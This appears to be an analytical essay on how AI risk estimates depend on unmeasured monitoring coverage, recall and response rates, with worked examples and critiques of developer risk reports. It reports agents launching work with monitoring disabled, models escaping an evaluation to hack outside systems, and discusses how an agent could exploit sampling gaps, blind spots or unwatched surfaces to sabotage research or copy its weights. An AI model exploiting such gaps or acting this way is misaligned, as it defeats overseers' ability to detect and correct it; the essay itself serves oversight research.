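# AI risk projections that assume an unmeasured level of oversight

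## What does it mean for a risk projection to assume oversight?

A risk projection for an AI system estimates how likely the system is to cause a stated harm over some period. Developers publish these estimates when they release a model or start using it internally, and outside forecasters make their own. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Inside an AI company, agents write code, run experiments and act on the company's computers. An agent with that much access could sabotage a safety test or copy data out of the company, so developers monitor their agents. When developers estimate the risk, they count this monitoring as one reason it is low.

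A developer might rate the risk from its internal agents as low because it monitors their actions. That rating depends on the share of actions it monitors. Monitoring 99% of them would give the rating some support, but at 30% the developer would need another argument for it. If the developer doesn't know the share, the rating assumes a level of oversight that nobody has measured.

Real risk assessments also assume some level of oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rated the overall risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low". It listed internal monitoring among the mitigations and said it hoped to improve that monitoring's coverage, which is the share of an AI system's relevant activity that some monitor or person examines (usually written c below). By August it had raised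 its rating of misalignment risk to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Readers can't tell from a one-word rating how much it would change if coverage were half of what the company assumed.

### Conditional risk and overall risk

A conditional projection is a risk estimate that holds only under a stated condition, in this case a level of oversight. Such projections are legitimate, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power make them whenever they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In this scheme, the scope contains the conditions under which the argument is valid, including any assumptions about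 how well the safeguards work.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million per year. They mention in the scope an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected violations to staff. They don't give the share of activity the assistant should read, and they hardly need to, because they argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm even if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer would have to base the argument on the safeguards, and without the share that argument would lack a premise. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer. They say reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until someone convinces them otherwise, so an unmeasured share counts against the developer's case.

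The trouble starts when the condition drops out between the body of an assessment and its headline. Write H for the harm and O for the event that oversight works at the assumed level. The law of total probability gives

P(H) = P(H | O) × P(O) + P(H | not O) × P(not O)

Suppose a developer has shown that the risk is 1% if oversight works. This gives P(H | O), but the overall risk also depends on two unknowns: the chance that oversight works, and the risk if it doesn't. Say the risk is 20% if oversight doesn't work. If oversight has a 90% chance of working, the overall risk is 0.9% plus 2%, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the case where oversight doesn't work, which the developer's 1% leaves out. If the chance is 50%, the overall risk is 10.5%, although the developer's finding hasn't changed.

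The risk without oversight could also turn out to be about 1%. Then the overall figure stays at 1% however well the monitors work, but the developer should stop citing them as a reason for it.

The two unknowns may also be correlated, which makes them harder to guess. An agent that can switch off its own monitor is probably more dangerous than the average unmonitored agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, notes that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. So an analyst who estimates P(H | not O) from ordinary agents that happen to run without a monitor will probably underestimate it.

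### What "monitored" can mean

Oversight works only if something examines the action, but a company can call an agent "monitored" when it only keeps a log. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* quotes a definition of agent monitoring as tracking and analysing an agent's behaviour, and a company can easily track behaviour without analysing it. A log that nobody opens provides zero coverage, though it may help investigators after an accident.

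A company may instead examine only a sample of activity. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company used to monitor some high-risk evaluations (tests it runs on models) in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The sampling rate is the fraction of activity on a given route that a company selects to examine.

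In the most common arrangement for internal agents, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes it, a separate AI model reads the transcripts and flags what looks suspicious. Human reviewers then look at flagged cases and decide what to do. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls this offline monitoring because the review comes after the agent has acted. People see very few of the transcripts, about 50 a week at Anthropic according to Pistillo and colleagues.

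One company may do several of these things. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report separately lists informal monitoring by staff in ordinary use, automatic offline monitoring of its coding tool Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. A company doing any one of these could truthfully say "We monitor our agents."

Coverage is therefore only the first quantity that a projection needs. The second is recall, r, the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags among those it examines. The third is the response rate, s, the share of flagged harmful actions that the company reviews and stops before the harm is done. Multiplied together they give effective oversight, the chance that the company examines, flags and stops one harmful action in time:

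k = c × r × s

Multiplying the three numbers doesn't require the steps to be independent, because recall is measured only on examined actions and the response rate only on flagged ones. But all three numbers must describe harmful actions. A company that examines 90% of its traffic has c = 0.9 only if harmful actions are as likely to be examined as harmless ones.

Timing affects s. If an agent can complete a harm in one step, purely offline review will never stop it, so s for that harm is zero no matter how good the monitor is. If an agent slowly sabotages a research project over several weeks, a flag in the first week can still save most of the work. After its incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to its evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs. This raises s in a way that more offline review could not.

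### Noticing a signal and acting on it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Software may help, but automated monitoring alone is not human oversight, because someone must be assigned to oversee the system and have the power to change what happens.

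Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring half as a signal detection problem. An overseer looks for cues that something is wrong, but some harmless actions look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The overseer therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

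The cue must first reach the overseer, which is what coverage measures. The overseer must then notice it and interpret it correctly, and recall depends on both. Finally, the overseer must act. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the person has the authority and skill to step in, and whether an effective intervention is available in the time left. These conditions determine the response rate.

When reviewers are few, lowering the threshold for flagging produces more flags but reduces the response rate. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that handles about 50 a week. At that pace, the team would need roughly two years to clear the backlog, though they note that it could speed up in an emergency. Even if every flag were correct, the agents would still be working while the flags awaited review.

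Human review can also have high coverage but provide little oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, recalls reports of military officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. Nominally, c was 100%, but the paper treats this as a case of a human who is present and not in control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further, holding that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight at all. This is a strong claim, since even a bored reviewer may stop something outrageous, but it is closer to the truth than counting each click as an examined action. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching.

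An AI monitor doesn't get bored and can read far more than any team could, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that it may share blind spots with the agent it watches. If "human oversight" in a projection refers to an AI monitor backed by a small review team, the projection should use the numbers for that arrangement.

### A share of what?

A coverage figure applies only to the traffic it was measured on, and companies tend to measure one surface at a time. A surface is a route by which a model is used, such as a coding tool, an internal API (the interface through which other software calls the model) or a training environment. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring. According to IT Brief Australia, that monitoring covered standard internal coding deployments, and the gap was mainly in bespoke or local setups. In July OpenAI's models escaped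 from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. The March figure could therefore have been accurate for internal coding without applying to the evaluations in July.

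Overall coverage is the average of each surface's coverage, weighted by its share of the relevant activity. If coding made up half of all agent activity and no other surface had a monitor, 99.9% coverage of coding would come to just under 50% overall. Calculating this for a real company requires the weights, and Charnock and colleagues write that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. Other safeguards have the same problem. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats.

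The share of transcripts that people review also depends on which transcripts are counted. The 50 that people at Anthropic read each week are one in 2,000 of those its monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that they are also one in every one to two million of all transcripts on its most-used internal platform. The first fraction is relevant to whether reviewers keep up with the flags, and the second to how much a person would see if the monitors failed.

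The total used to calculate monitoring coverage leaves out some activity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to read it. If the company computed coverage only from correctly classified traffic, its figure would stay high while true coverage fell.

### Assumed, planned, measured, verified

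Two projections can use the same value of c but deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on where the value came from. An assumed value is one that an analyst or rule-maker supplies because the argument requires it. An article in Tech Policy Press contends that regulators and safety experts are doing this on a large scale, by taking for granted a monitoring infrastructure that banks, hospitals and other users of agents do not have. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, but the requirement is not evidence that they do.

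A planned figure describes oversight that a company intends to build. Examples are Google DeepMind's roadmap for monitoring its own internal agents, mentioned in the same article, and Anthropic's hope of better coverage. Plans are some evidence about the future, particularly if they have a date and a budget. They are not evidence about the risk from agents already at work, so a projection for this year should not assume coverage planned for next year.

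Figures that the developer has measured itself are real evidence, but their value depends on what the developer measured. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors' recall on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often they pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective either system is overall from what the companies have published.

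A figure is verified when someone outside the company has checked it with enough access to discover whether it is wrong. The closest example is METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. The exercise showed that the monitoring missed agents outside Claude Code and the calls of subagents, the helpers that an agent launches for parts of a task. An outside check can therefore lower a figure as well as confirm it. Charnock and colleagues warn that monitoring setups change continuously, so a result from March may not describe the system in September.

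A single projection often mixes these states, with c measured on one surface, r measured on synthetic attacks and s assumed. The product k is only as well established as its weakest factor, which at present is usually s. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the human reviewers who back up the monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate that step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

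## How does coverage change the estimated risk?

Oversight lowers a risk estimate by the share of harmful attempts that it stops. If a model attempts serious harm in a given year with probability a, and the company stops an attempt with probability k, the remaining risk is

risk = a × (1 − k)

As before, k is the product of coverage, recall and response rate, c × r × s.

In an invented example, a developer puts the chance that its model attempts serious harm this year at 2% and will accept a yearly risk of up to 1%. It assumes c = 0.9, r = 0.8 and s = 0.9. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, it would examine 900, flag 720 and stop 648, so k is 0.648 and 352 actions get through. If the threat is one irreversible act, the yearly risk is 2% × 0.352, or 0.70%, which the developer can accept. Without oversight the risk would be 2%, so the decision to go ahead depends on k, and therefore on a coverage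 figure that the developer has only assumed.

The formula counts every attempt that oversight misses as a success, although many would fail because the model made a mistake. It also treats a as fixed, although a model that expects to be watched might make fewer attempts. Both simplifications make 0.70% a little pessimistic. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly multiplies the probability of a kind of misalignment by the expected harm and by the fraction of harm left unmitigated. The last term corresponds to 1 − k. thezvi accepts this calculation as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

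### One act or a series of attempts

Now suppose the model tries n times. Oversight misses the first attempt with probability 1 − k, and if the attempts are independent it misses each later one with the same probability. The chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − k)^n

For ten attempts in the invented example, this is 0.352 to the tenth power, or about 0.003%. Multiplying by the 2% chance that the model attempts anything gives a yearly risk of about six in ten million. With n = 1 and everything else the same, the risk was 0.70%.

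The smaller number applies only to some threats. The formula gives the chance that oversight never stops anything, which equals the chance of harm only if the harm requires the whole series to go unnoticed. Slow sabotage of a research project is an example, because catching one act would lead staff to recheck the rest of the work. An agent that copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server needs to succeed only once, so n = 1.

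When a model repeatedly attempts an irreversible act, one success is enough to cause the harm. If the developer shuts the model down at the first catch, the harm happens only if the first attempt gets through, and the risk stays at 0.70%. If the developer treats each catch as an isolated fault and lets the model carry on, oversight has to stop all ten attempts. The chance of that is 0.648^10, or 1.3%, so the yearly risk is almost the full 2%. Using (1 − k)^n here would understate the risk by a factor of more than ten thousand.

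Anthropic (2025) made the same distinction qualitatively in its pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. It found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable and undetected execution, and less reassurance against one-off actions.

In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once. Suppose the model meets n good opportunities and independently attacks on each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% when n is large. In the other 63% of cases, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

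The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. The 63% combines a 37% chance that the model never attacks with a 26% chance that it attacks at least twice. A developer who wants to know what happens if the model does attack has to exclude the cases where it never does. About 58% of the remaining cases (37 in 63) contain exactly one attack. That share rises to about 95% if the expected number of attacks over all the opportunities is 0.1. Anthropic adds that the model is unlikely to tune its attack rate perfectly, but a rate below 1/n makes lone attacks more common among the cases with any attack. The formula (1 − k)^n therefore applies to a model that would attack often, and a developer who uses it needs evidence that the model would do so.

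The "caught at least once" argument also assumes that catching one attempt prevents later ones. thezvi is sceptical of the argument partly because dangerous misalignment might not look different from the misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate. If reviewers dismiss a flagged attempt as a familiar quirk, the agent continues and its later attempts still add to the risk.

### What a sample can find

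A company that samples a fraction c of its traffic will examine only some of the attempts. The number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of examining at least one is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − c)^n reaches 0.95, which is roughly 3/c when c is small. The table uses four sampling rates that Anthropic has reported for different parts of its internal traffic, and the last column also accounts for the recall of 0.8 from the invented example.

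| Sampling rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of examining at least one | Attempts for a 95% chance of flagging at least one (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 14 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,871 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 18,722 |

Sampling is a reasonable defence against an agent that misbehaves every day if coverage is 25%. With 0.2% coverage, the agent could misbehave every day for four years and still have a more than 5% chance that nobody had examined any of its attempts.

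The table is based on one chance of selection per attempt, which can be too pessimistic. Anthropic points out that most transcripts contain many actions, so a monitor that samples 25% of certain tool calls (steps in which the agent operates software) still covers most prompts from Anthropic's common agent programs. Each sampled call comes with the transcript that led up to it. If an agent does something harmful and then makes nine more calls, the monitor therefore has ten chances to select a transcript that includes the harmful action. The probability of selecting at least one is 94% at a 25% sampling rate, but only 2% at 0.2%. If the harmful action is in the last call of a session, the monitor has one chance at either rate.

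The table can also be read backwards, to infer how many incidents occurred from how many were found. A developer does this when it cites monitoring that has found nothing. Suppose a company samples 0.2% of a surface all year and finds no incidents. If there had been 1,000, the sample would have missed all of them with a probability of 13.5%. Even if the monitor catches every incident in the sample, the company can rule out only 1,497 incidents or more at the usual 95% confidence level. If that monitor finds one incident, the natural estimate is about 500 in total. With a recall of 0.8, finding none rules out only 1,871 or more.

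Veterinary authorities have the same problem when declaring a country free of an animal disease. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* defines the sensitivity of a surveillance system as the average probability of detecting at least one infected animal if the disease is present at or above a stated minimum level. The table uses the same calculation, but without that stated level and with agent actions instead of deer. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, which assesses whether the country has a negligible risk of the sheep disease scrapie, accepts that no sampling plan can prove that a disease is absent. Confidence depends on the sample size, the minimum level of disease that the survey is designed to find, and the accuracy of the test. A developer that cites a clean monitoring record should likewise report how many actions it examined, how many incidents would have had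 to occur for it to expect to see one, and how often its monitor recognises an incident.

### Common blind spots

All of these calculations assume that each attempt is an independent chance to catch the model. That assumption fails if whatever hid the first attempt also hides the rest. This can happen when the attempts share a blind spot, such as a setting that turns off the monitor for every task an agent runs.

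Suppose the developer in the invented example has a 10% chance of such a blind spot, in which case oversight stops nothing. To keep the average k at 0.648, k has to be 0.72 when there is no blind spot. The chance of missing all n attempts is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.72)^n

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't shrink at all.

| Attempts | Yearly risk if misses are independent | Yearly risk with a 10% chance of a common blind spot |
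|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 0.20% |

The blind spot doesn't change the estimate for a single act, because the average k is the same. For ten attempts, it raises the estimate more than three-thousandfold, from six in ten million to about 0.2%. The yearly risk can't fall below 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, however many attempts the model makes. That is still under the developer's 1% limit, but the blind spot changes what the developer should work on. A better monitor would hardly reduce the risk from a long series, because nearly all of that risk comes from the blind spot, whereas halving the chance of a blind spot would halve the risk.

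The 10% is invented, but gaps of this kind are real. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a setting that kept Anthropic's filters against biological weapons from running on contractors' chats for eleven months and also turned off the logging of what the filters flagged. About 133 million exchanges passed with no recorded flags. An analyst who treated each exchange as an independent chance to detect a problem would have taken the absence of flags as overwhelming evidence that nothing was wrong.

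Recall can also vary widely between attack strategies. In the METR exercise at Anthropic, the monitor caught most of the human-designed strategies but caught the best one about 0% of the time. Average recall doesn't show this weakness, which an agent that happened on the best strategy could exploit repeatedly. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such weaknesses, since it doesn't know about them and gets no feedback to learn from, but concedes that this protection relies significantly on obscurity. A person who planted instructions in the training data could give every copy of the model the same evasion strategy, and the copies' attempts would then succeed or fail together.

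### Weighting coverage by danger

A company can easily measure the share of its traffic that it examines, but c has to be the share of harmful actions that it examines, and harmful actions may be concentrated on a few surfaces.

Suppose the invented developer runs its model on two surfaces. It examines all the traffic from a coding tool, which makes up 90% of the total, and none of the remaining 10%, which comes from evaluations. Coverage weighted by traffic is 0.9, as the developer assumed. But if half of all harmful attempts would come from evaluations, where the model may be working on hacking tasks with few restrictions, coverage weighted by attempts is only 0.5. Then k is 0.36, and the risk from one irreversible act is 1.28%, above the limit. If nine in ten attempts would come from evaluations, oversight barely reduces the risk, which is then 1.86%.

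An analyst should generally weight each surface's coverage by its share of the expected harm, which is the likelihood of an attempt there times its severity. These weights are hard to know, but the analyst can start from what an agent on each surface can reach, such as the open internet or the company's own clusters. Traffic is a poor substitute for these weights. All the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating took place on a surface that the company sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

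An uncovered surface also acts as a common blind spot. If an agent makes ten attempts, each equally likely to fall on either of the two surfaces, there is about a 1.2% chance that oversight misses all of them, and the yearly risk is 0.02%. If the agent makes all ten attempts on one surface, there is an even chance that nobody watches that surface, and the yearly risk is 1%, even though average coverage is 0.5 in both cases.

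The calculation so far assumes that the agent doesn't choose which surface it acts on, which is what allows the monitor's recall r to be multiplied by an average coverage c. Anthropic makes this assumption explicitly for Mythos Preview. It acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage, but it judges that Mythos Preview wouldn't exploit them reliably, so the gaps act more like a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall.

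Engineers who protect nuclear material assume the opposite. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a text from a nuclear security training course, calculates a site's effectiveness separately for every path an intruder could take, then gives the whole site the lowest score. By that rule, the invented developer has a k of zero and a yearly risk of 2%, because it doesn't watch evaluations at all.

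Whether a forecast should average across surfaces or use the least-watched one depends on whether the AI model can tell where it is being watched. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking Opus 4 to sabotage tasks often enough to succeed at least once but rarely enough to avoid spot checks. The model did extremely badly when monitoring was intermittent, as in a real deployment, and somewhat better when monitored and unmonitored tasks were obviously different. Surfaces usually are obviously different, since an agent can tell a coding session from an evaluation. Averaging was probably reasonable for Opus 4, but a forecast for a more capable model should also give the estimate for the least-watched surface.

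Danger weights can also help a company decide where to spend its monitoring budget. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, a study of cattle disease in Switzerland, drew as many farms as possible from the groups whose combinations of risk factors yielded the most information, to keep the total sample small. A developer that moved some reviews from routine coding to its most dangerous surface might reduce its risk even if its traffic-weighted coverage fell.

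### How delay enters the estimate

Detection reduces risk only if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. Nuclear engineers include this condition in their formula for effectiveness, which Matter defines as the probability of interrupting the intruder times the probability of then gaining control. The first probability counts only alarms up to the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. Alarms beyond that point do not raise the calculated effectiveness, however reliable they are.

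In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an intruder needs 130 seconds to steal material and guards need 50 seconds to respond. An alarm at the building door leaves 75 seconds, which is enough. Once the intruder is through the storage-room door, only 50 seconds remain, which leaves the guards no margin. A sensor on the containers inside could detect every attempt and still alert the guards too late to prevent the theft.

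For AI oversight, s should account for the delay between a harmful action and the company's response. Suppose this delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten days, and the response always works if it comes in time. If the harm takes nine days to complete, s is 0.9, as in the invented example. If it takes one day, s is 0.1, k falls to 0.072 and the risk rises to 1.86%, even though coverage and recall are unchanged. If it takes a second, s is practically zero and the risk is about 2%. The developer's figure of 0.70% for one irreversible act therefore assumes that the act is slow or that something holds it back until the review is finished. Anthropic also calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions.

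Late detection is more useful when the company can still undo the damage. Staff can remove a hidden flaw from a program if they find it before anyone exploits it, and they can restore deleted files while a backup exists. In such cases, they need to detect the action before recovery becomes impossible, which may be weeks later. But companies can take a long time to notice. According to thezvi, models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

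Thin sampling also delays detection, even if reviewers answer every flag immediately. If a surface is sampled at 0.2% and recall is 0.8, each attempt has a 0.16% chance of being flagged, so on average about 624 attempts pass before the first flag. For an agent that makes one attempt a day, that is roughly 20 months of damage to find and undo.

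## Where do published risk assessments rely on oversight?

Developers don't publish a value for k, but some of their risk assessments depend on one. This is easiest to see in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

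Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behaviour after its safeguards have taken effect. It considers eight routes to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, backdoors that a later model could exploit, and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Claims 7 and 8 separately cover harm by other routes and misalignment that a person or an AI engineers on purpose.

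The remaining risk comes from three kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think its models have it. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three terms, and it adds up the results:

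risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

It then argues for a rating of most terms in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | See probability | Low (Claim 5) |

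Oversight enters most visibly in the last column, which corresponds to 1 − k for a single act.

Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so it can't call the risk from known misalignment low on the grounds that misbehavior is unlikely. It argues instead that the harm is low because the models were only trying to do well at their tasks. A reader who doubts this has to rely on the safeguards.

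For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". thezvi rejects even that, arguing that a model that is misaligned across most of its behaviour without anyone knowing has already got past the checks that should have found it, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated the harm. This seems right. The unmitigated fraction has to be the one for cases where detection has already failed, and k is probably much lower in those cases than on average. The low rating for this kind of misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that it is very unlikely to exist.

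### The chain in Claim 5.1

Anthropic makes its most detailed case for monitoring in Claim 5.1. The claim covers reversible harms from internal use, except for diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly puts less than full effort into safety research. Anthropic reasons in four steps:

1. A model that takes harmful actions will probably attempt them several times.
2. Many of those attempts will probably fall on monitored surfaces.
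3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one of them.
4. Once it has detected one, it will probably mitigate the harm.

Each of the four steps assumes the one before, so their probabilities multiply. If "probably" means 90% for each step, the whole chain holds 66% of the time, and up to 34% of the harm is left unmitigated. If it means 80%, the chain holds 41% of the time. These are worst cases, since an attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to oversight. But four steps that are each likely to hold can still combine into a fairly weak assurance, and Anthropic doesn't give a number for any of them.

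The step about monitored surfaces depends most directly on a coverage figure. To support that step, Anthropic would have to know how much of its agents' activity happens where a monitor is running, giving more weight to areas where harmful attempts are more likely.

A surface can count as monitored even when the monitor reads very little of it, so the step about detection also needs the sampling rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts on monitored surfaces, each attempt has one chance of being selected, and the monitor flags 80% of the attempts it reads. The chance of flagging at least one attempt is 98.8% at a 25% sampling rate and about 3% at a 0.2% rate. Anthropic uses both rates, so an attempt "on a monitored surface" could be sampled at either.

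A paper can claim that a model will try several times without giving a coverage figure, but the number of attempts required depends on coverage.

The last step depends on the response rate and on what counts as detection. A second filter screens the flags from Anthropic's monitors before staff see them, so the flags it discards can't lead to mitigation. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

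### Harms that monitoring can't reverse

Claim 5.3 covers irreversible harms from internal use. Offline review comes too late to prevent these, so the argument has to rely on measures that block an action before it happens. Anthropic lists security around the model weights, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that stop dangerous commands.

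A blocking classifier protects only the deployments that run it, and a sandbox restricts only the agents inside it. Evaluating Claim 5.3 therefore requires knowing what share of dangerous activity is subject to a working block, which could be quite different from the share that a monitor reviews afterwards.

Anthropic narrows the claim to two routes, a model that escapes with its weights and one that keeps running inside the company without permission, and argues that it would probably mitigate either. thezvi accepts that Anthropic might detect a lasting rogue deployment, because such a deployment would need a lot of resources. He is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and he rejects the argument that it could limit the damage afterwards. His position is stronger, because Anthropic's monitors don't cover a copy running on someone else's computers,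 so any mitigation would have to come from outside the company.

Claim 5.4 concerns the model's use by customers, where Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely than inside the company. It says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company has since told prospective investors, in an October 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

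### How coverage affects the probability terms

Poor coverage affects more than the last column of Anthropic's table, because Anthropic also uses monitoring to argue that dangerous misalignment is unlikely to exist.

Part of the case for Claim 3 is an inference from earlier Claude models, which resemble the current ones and came from similar training. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have noticed if those models had been severely and pervasively misaligned. It noticed no such misalignment, so the current models are probably not misaligned in that way either.

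The middle step is an assumption about oversight, because finding nothing is good evidence only if someone examined enough of the models' behaviour and could recognise misalignment in it. Even a small sample might be enough to detect pervasive misalignment, since the signs would be everywhere. thezvi, who is otherwise critical of the report, agrees that Anthropic would probably know. The same reasoning is much weaker for context-dependent misalignment, which might appear only in a setting that hardly anyone examines, and Anthropic says it is less confident about this case.

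The argument also depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Anthropic's evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without leaving traces and at disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Claim 1 mainly supports recall, because a monitor that reads a transcript is more likely to catch a model that can't hide its intentions, but it doesn't help when no monitor reads the transcript.

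The probability and mitigation terms both rely on the same monitoring, so an error in estimating its coverage affects both. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of dangerous misalignment at 1%, because monitoring has found none, and the fraction left unmitigated at 20%, because monitoring would catch most of it. The product is 0.2%. If coverage is much lower than the analyst thought, both numbers should rise. If each triples, to 3% and 60%, the product is 1.8%, nine times as high.

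A reader of the August report could easily miss how much depends on monitoring coverage. The four entries in its main list of limitations are all about the models: stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected. The limitations of the monitoring system appear in an appendix, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic withheld the details of some of them from the public version. There is a decent reason to withhold these details, since future models might learn about the gaps from their training data, but outsiders can't judge how large the gaps are without them.

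### Why "very low" became "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated misalignment risk "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

According to the commentary, the main cause was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In ten of 122 runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report. Since the institute ran the test itself, it is hard to see how all the incidents could have occurred on Anthropic's thinly sampled surface, as the commentary claims.

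Anthropic changed its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, not because its formula gave a new result. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi agrees with the caution but points out that "very low" was never available, because the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low" under Claim 8. The overall risk is a sum that includes this risk, so it can't be smaller.

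In the same report, Anthropic also went back and raised its February rating for the production of known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating relied on real-time filters that turned out not to run on contractors' chats. The Next Web quotes the company's explanation that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The rating rose when Anthropic corrected this false assumption about coverage, even though the models hadn't changed and the company's later search of the contractors' chats found no evidence of concerning misuse.

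### Words or numbers

Anthropic argues for verbal ratings on the grounds that nobody can defend a precise probability. It writes that the probabilities for the risk from automated research "are difficult to assess" and that its staff do not agree on a specific likelihood. This argument has some merit. A figure of 0.7% for an event that has never happened may look like a measurement when it is only a guess, and readers tend to remember the figure without remembering that it was a guess.

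thezvi answers that the words have no strict definitions either. If nobody has said where "very low" ends and "low" begins, a rating can't be wrong, and he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would himself be inclined to say "medium". Two readers could agree on every fact in the report and still choose different words.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for some terms than for others. The likelihood that a model has hidden goals is hard to estimate, but a company can measure coverage by counting the transcripts it has and the transcripts its monitors read. Weighting the count by danger takes judgement, but much less than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. So a developer could keep its verbal rating and still publish the coverage figure behind it.

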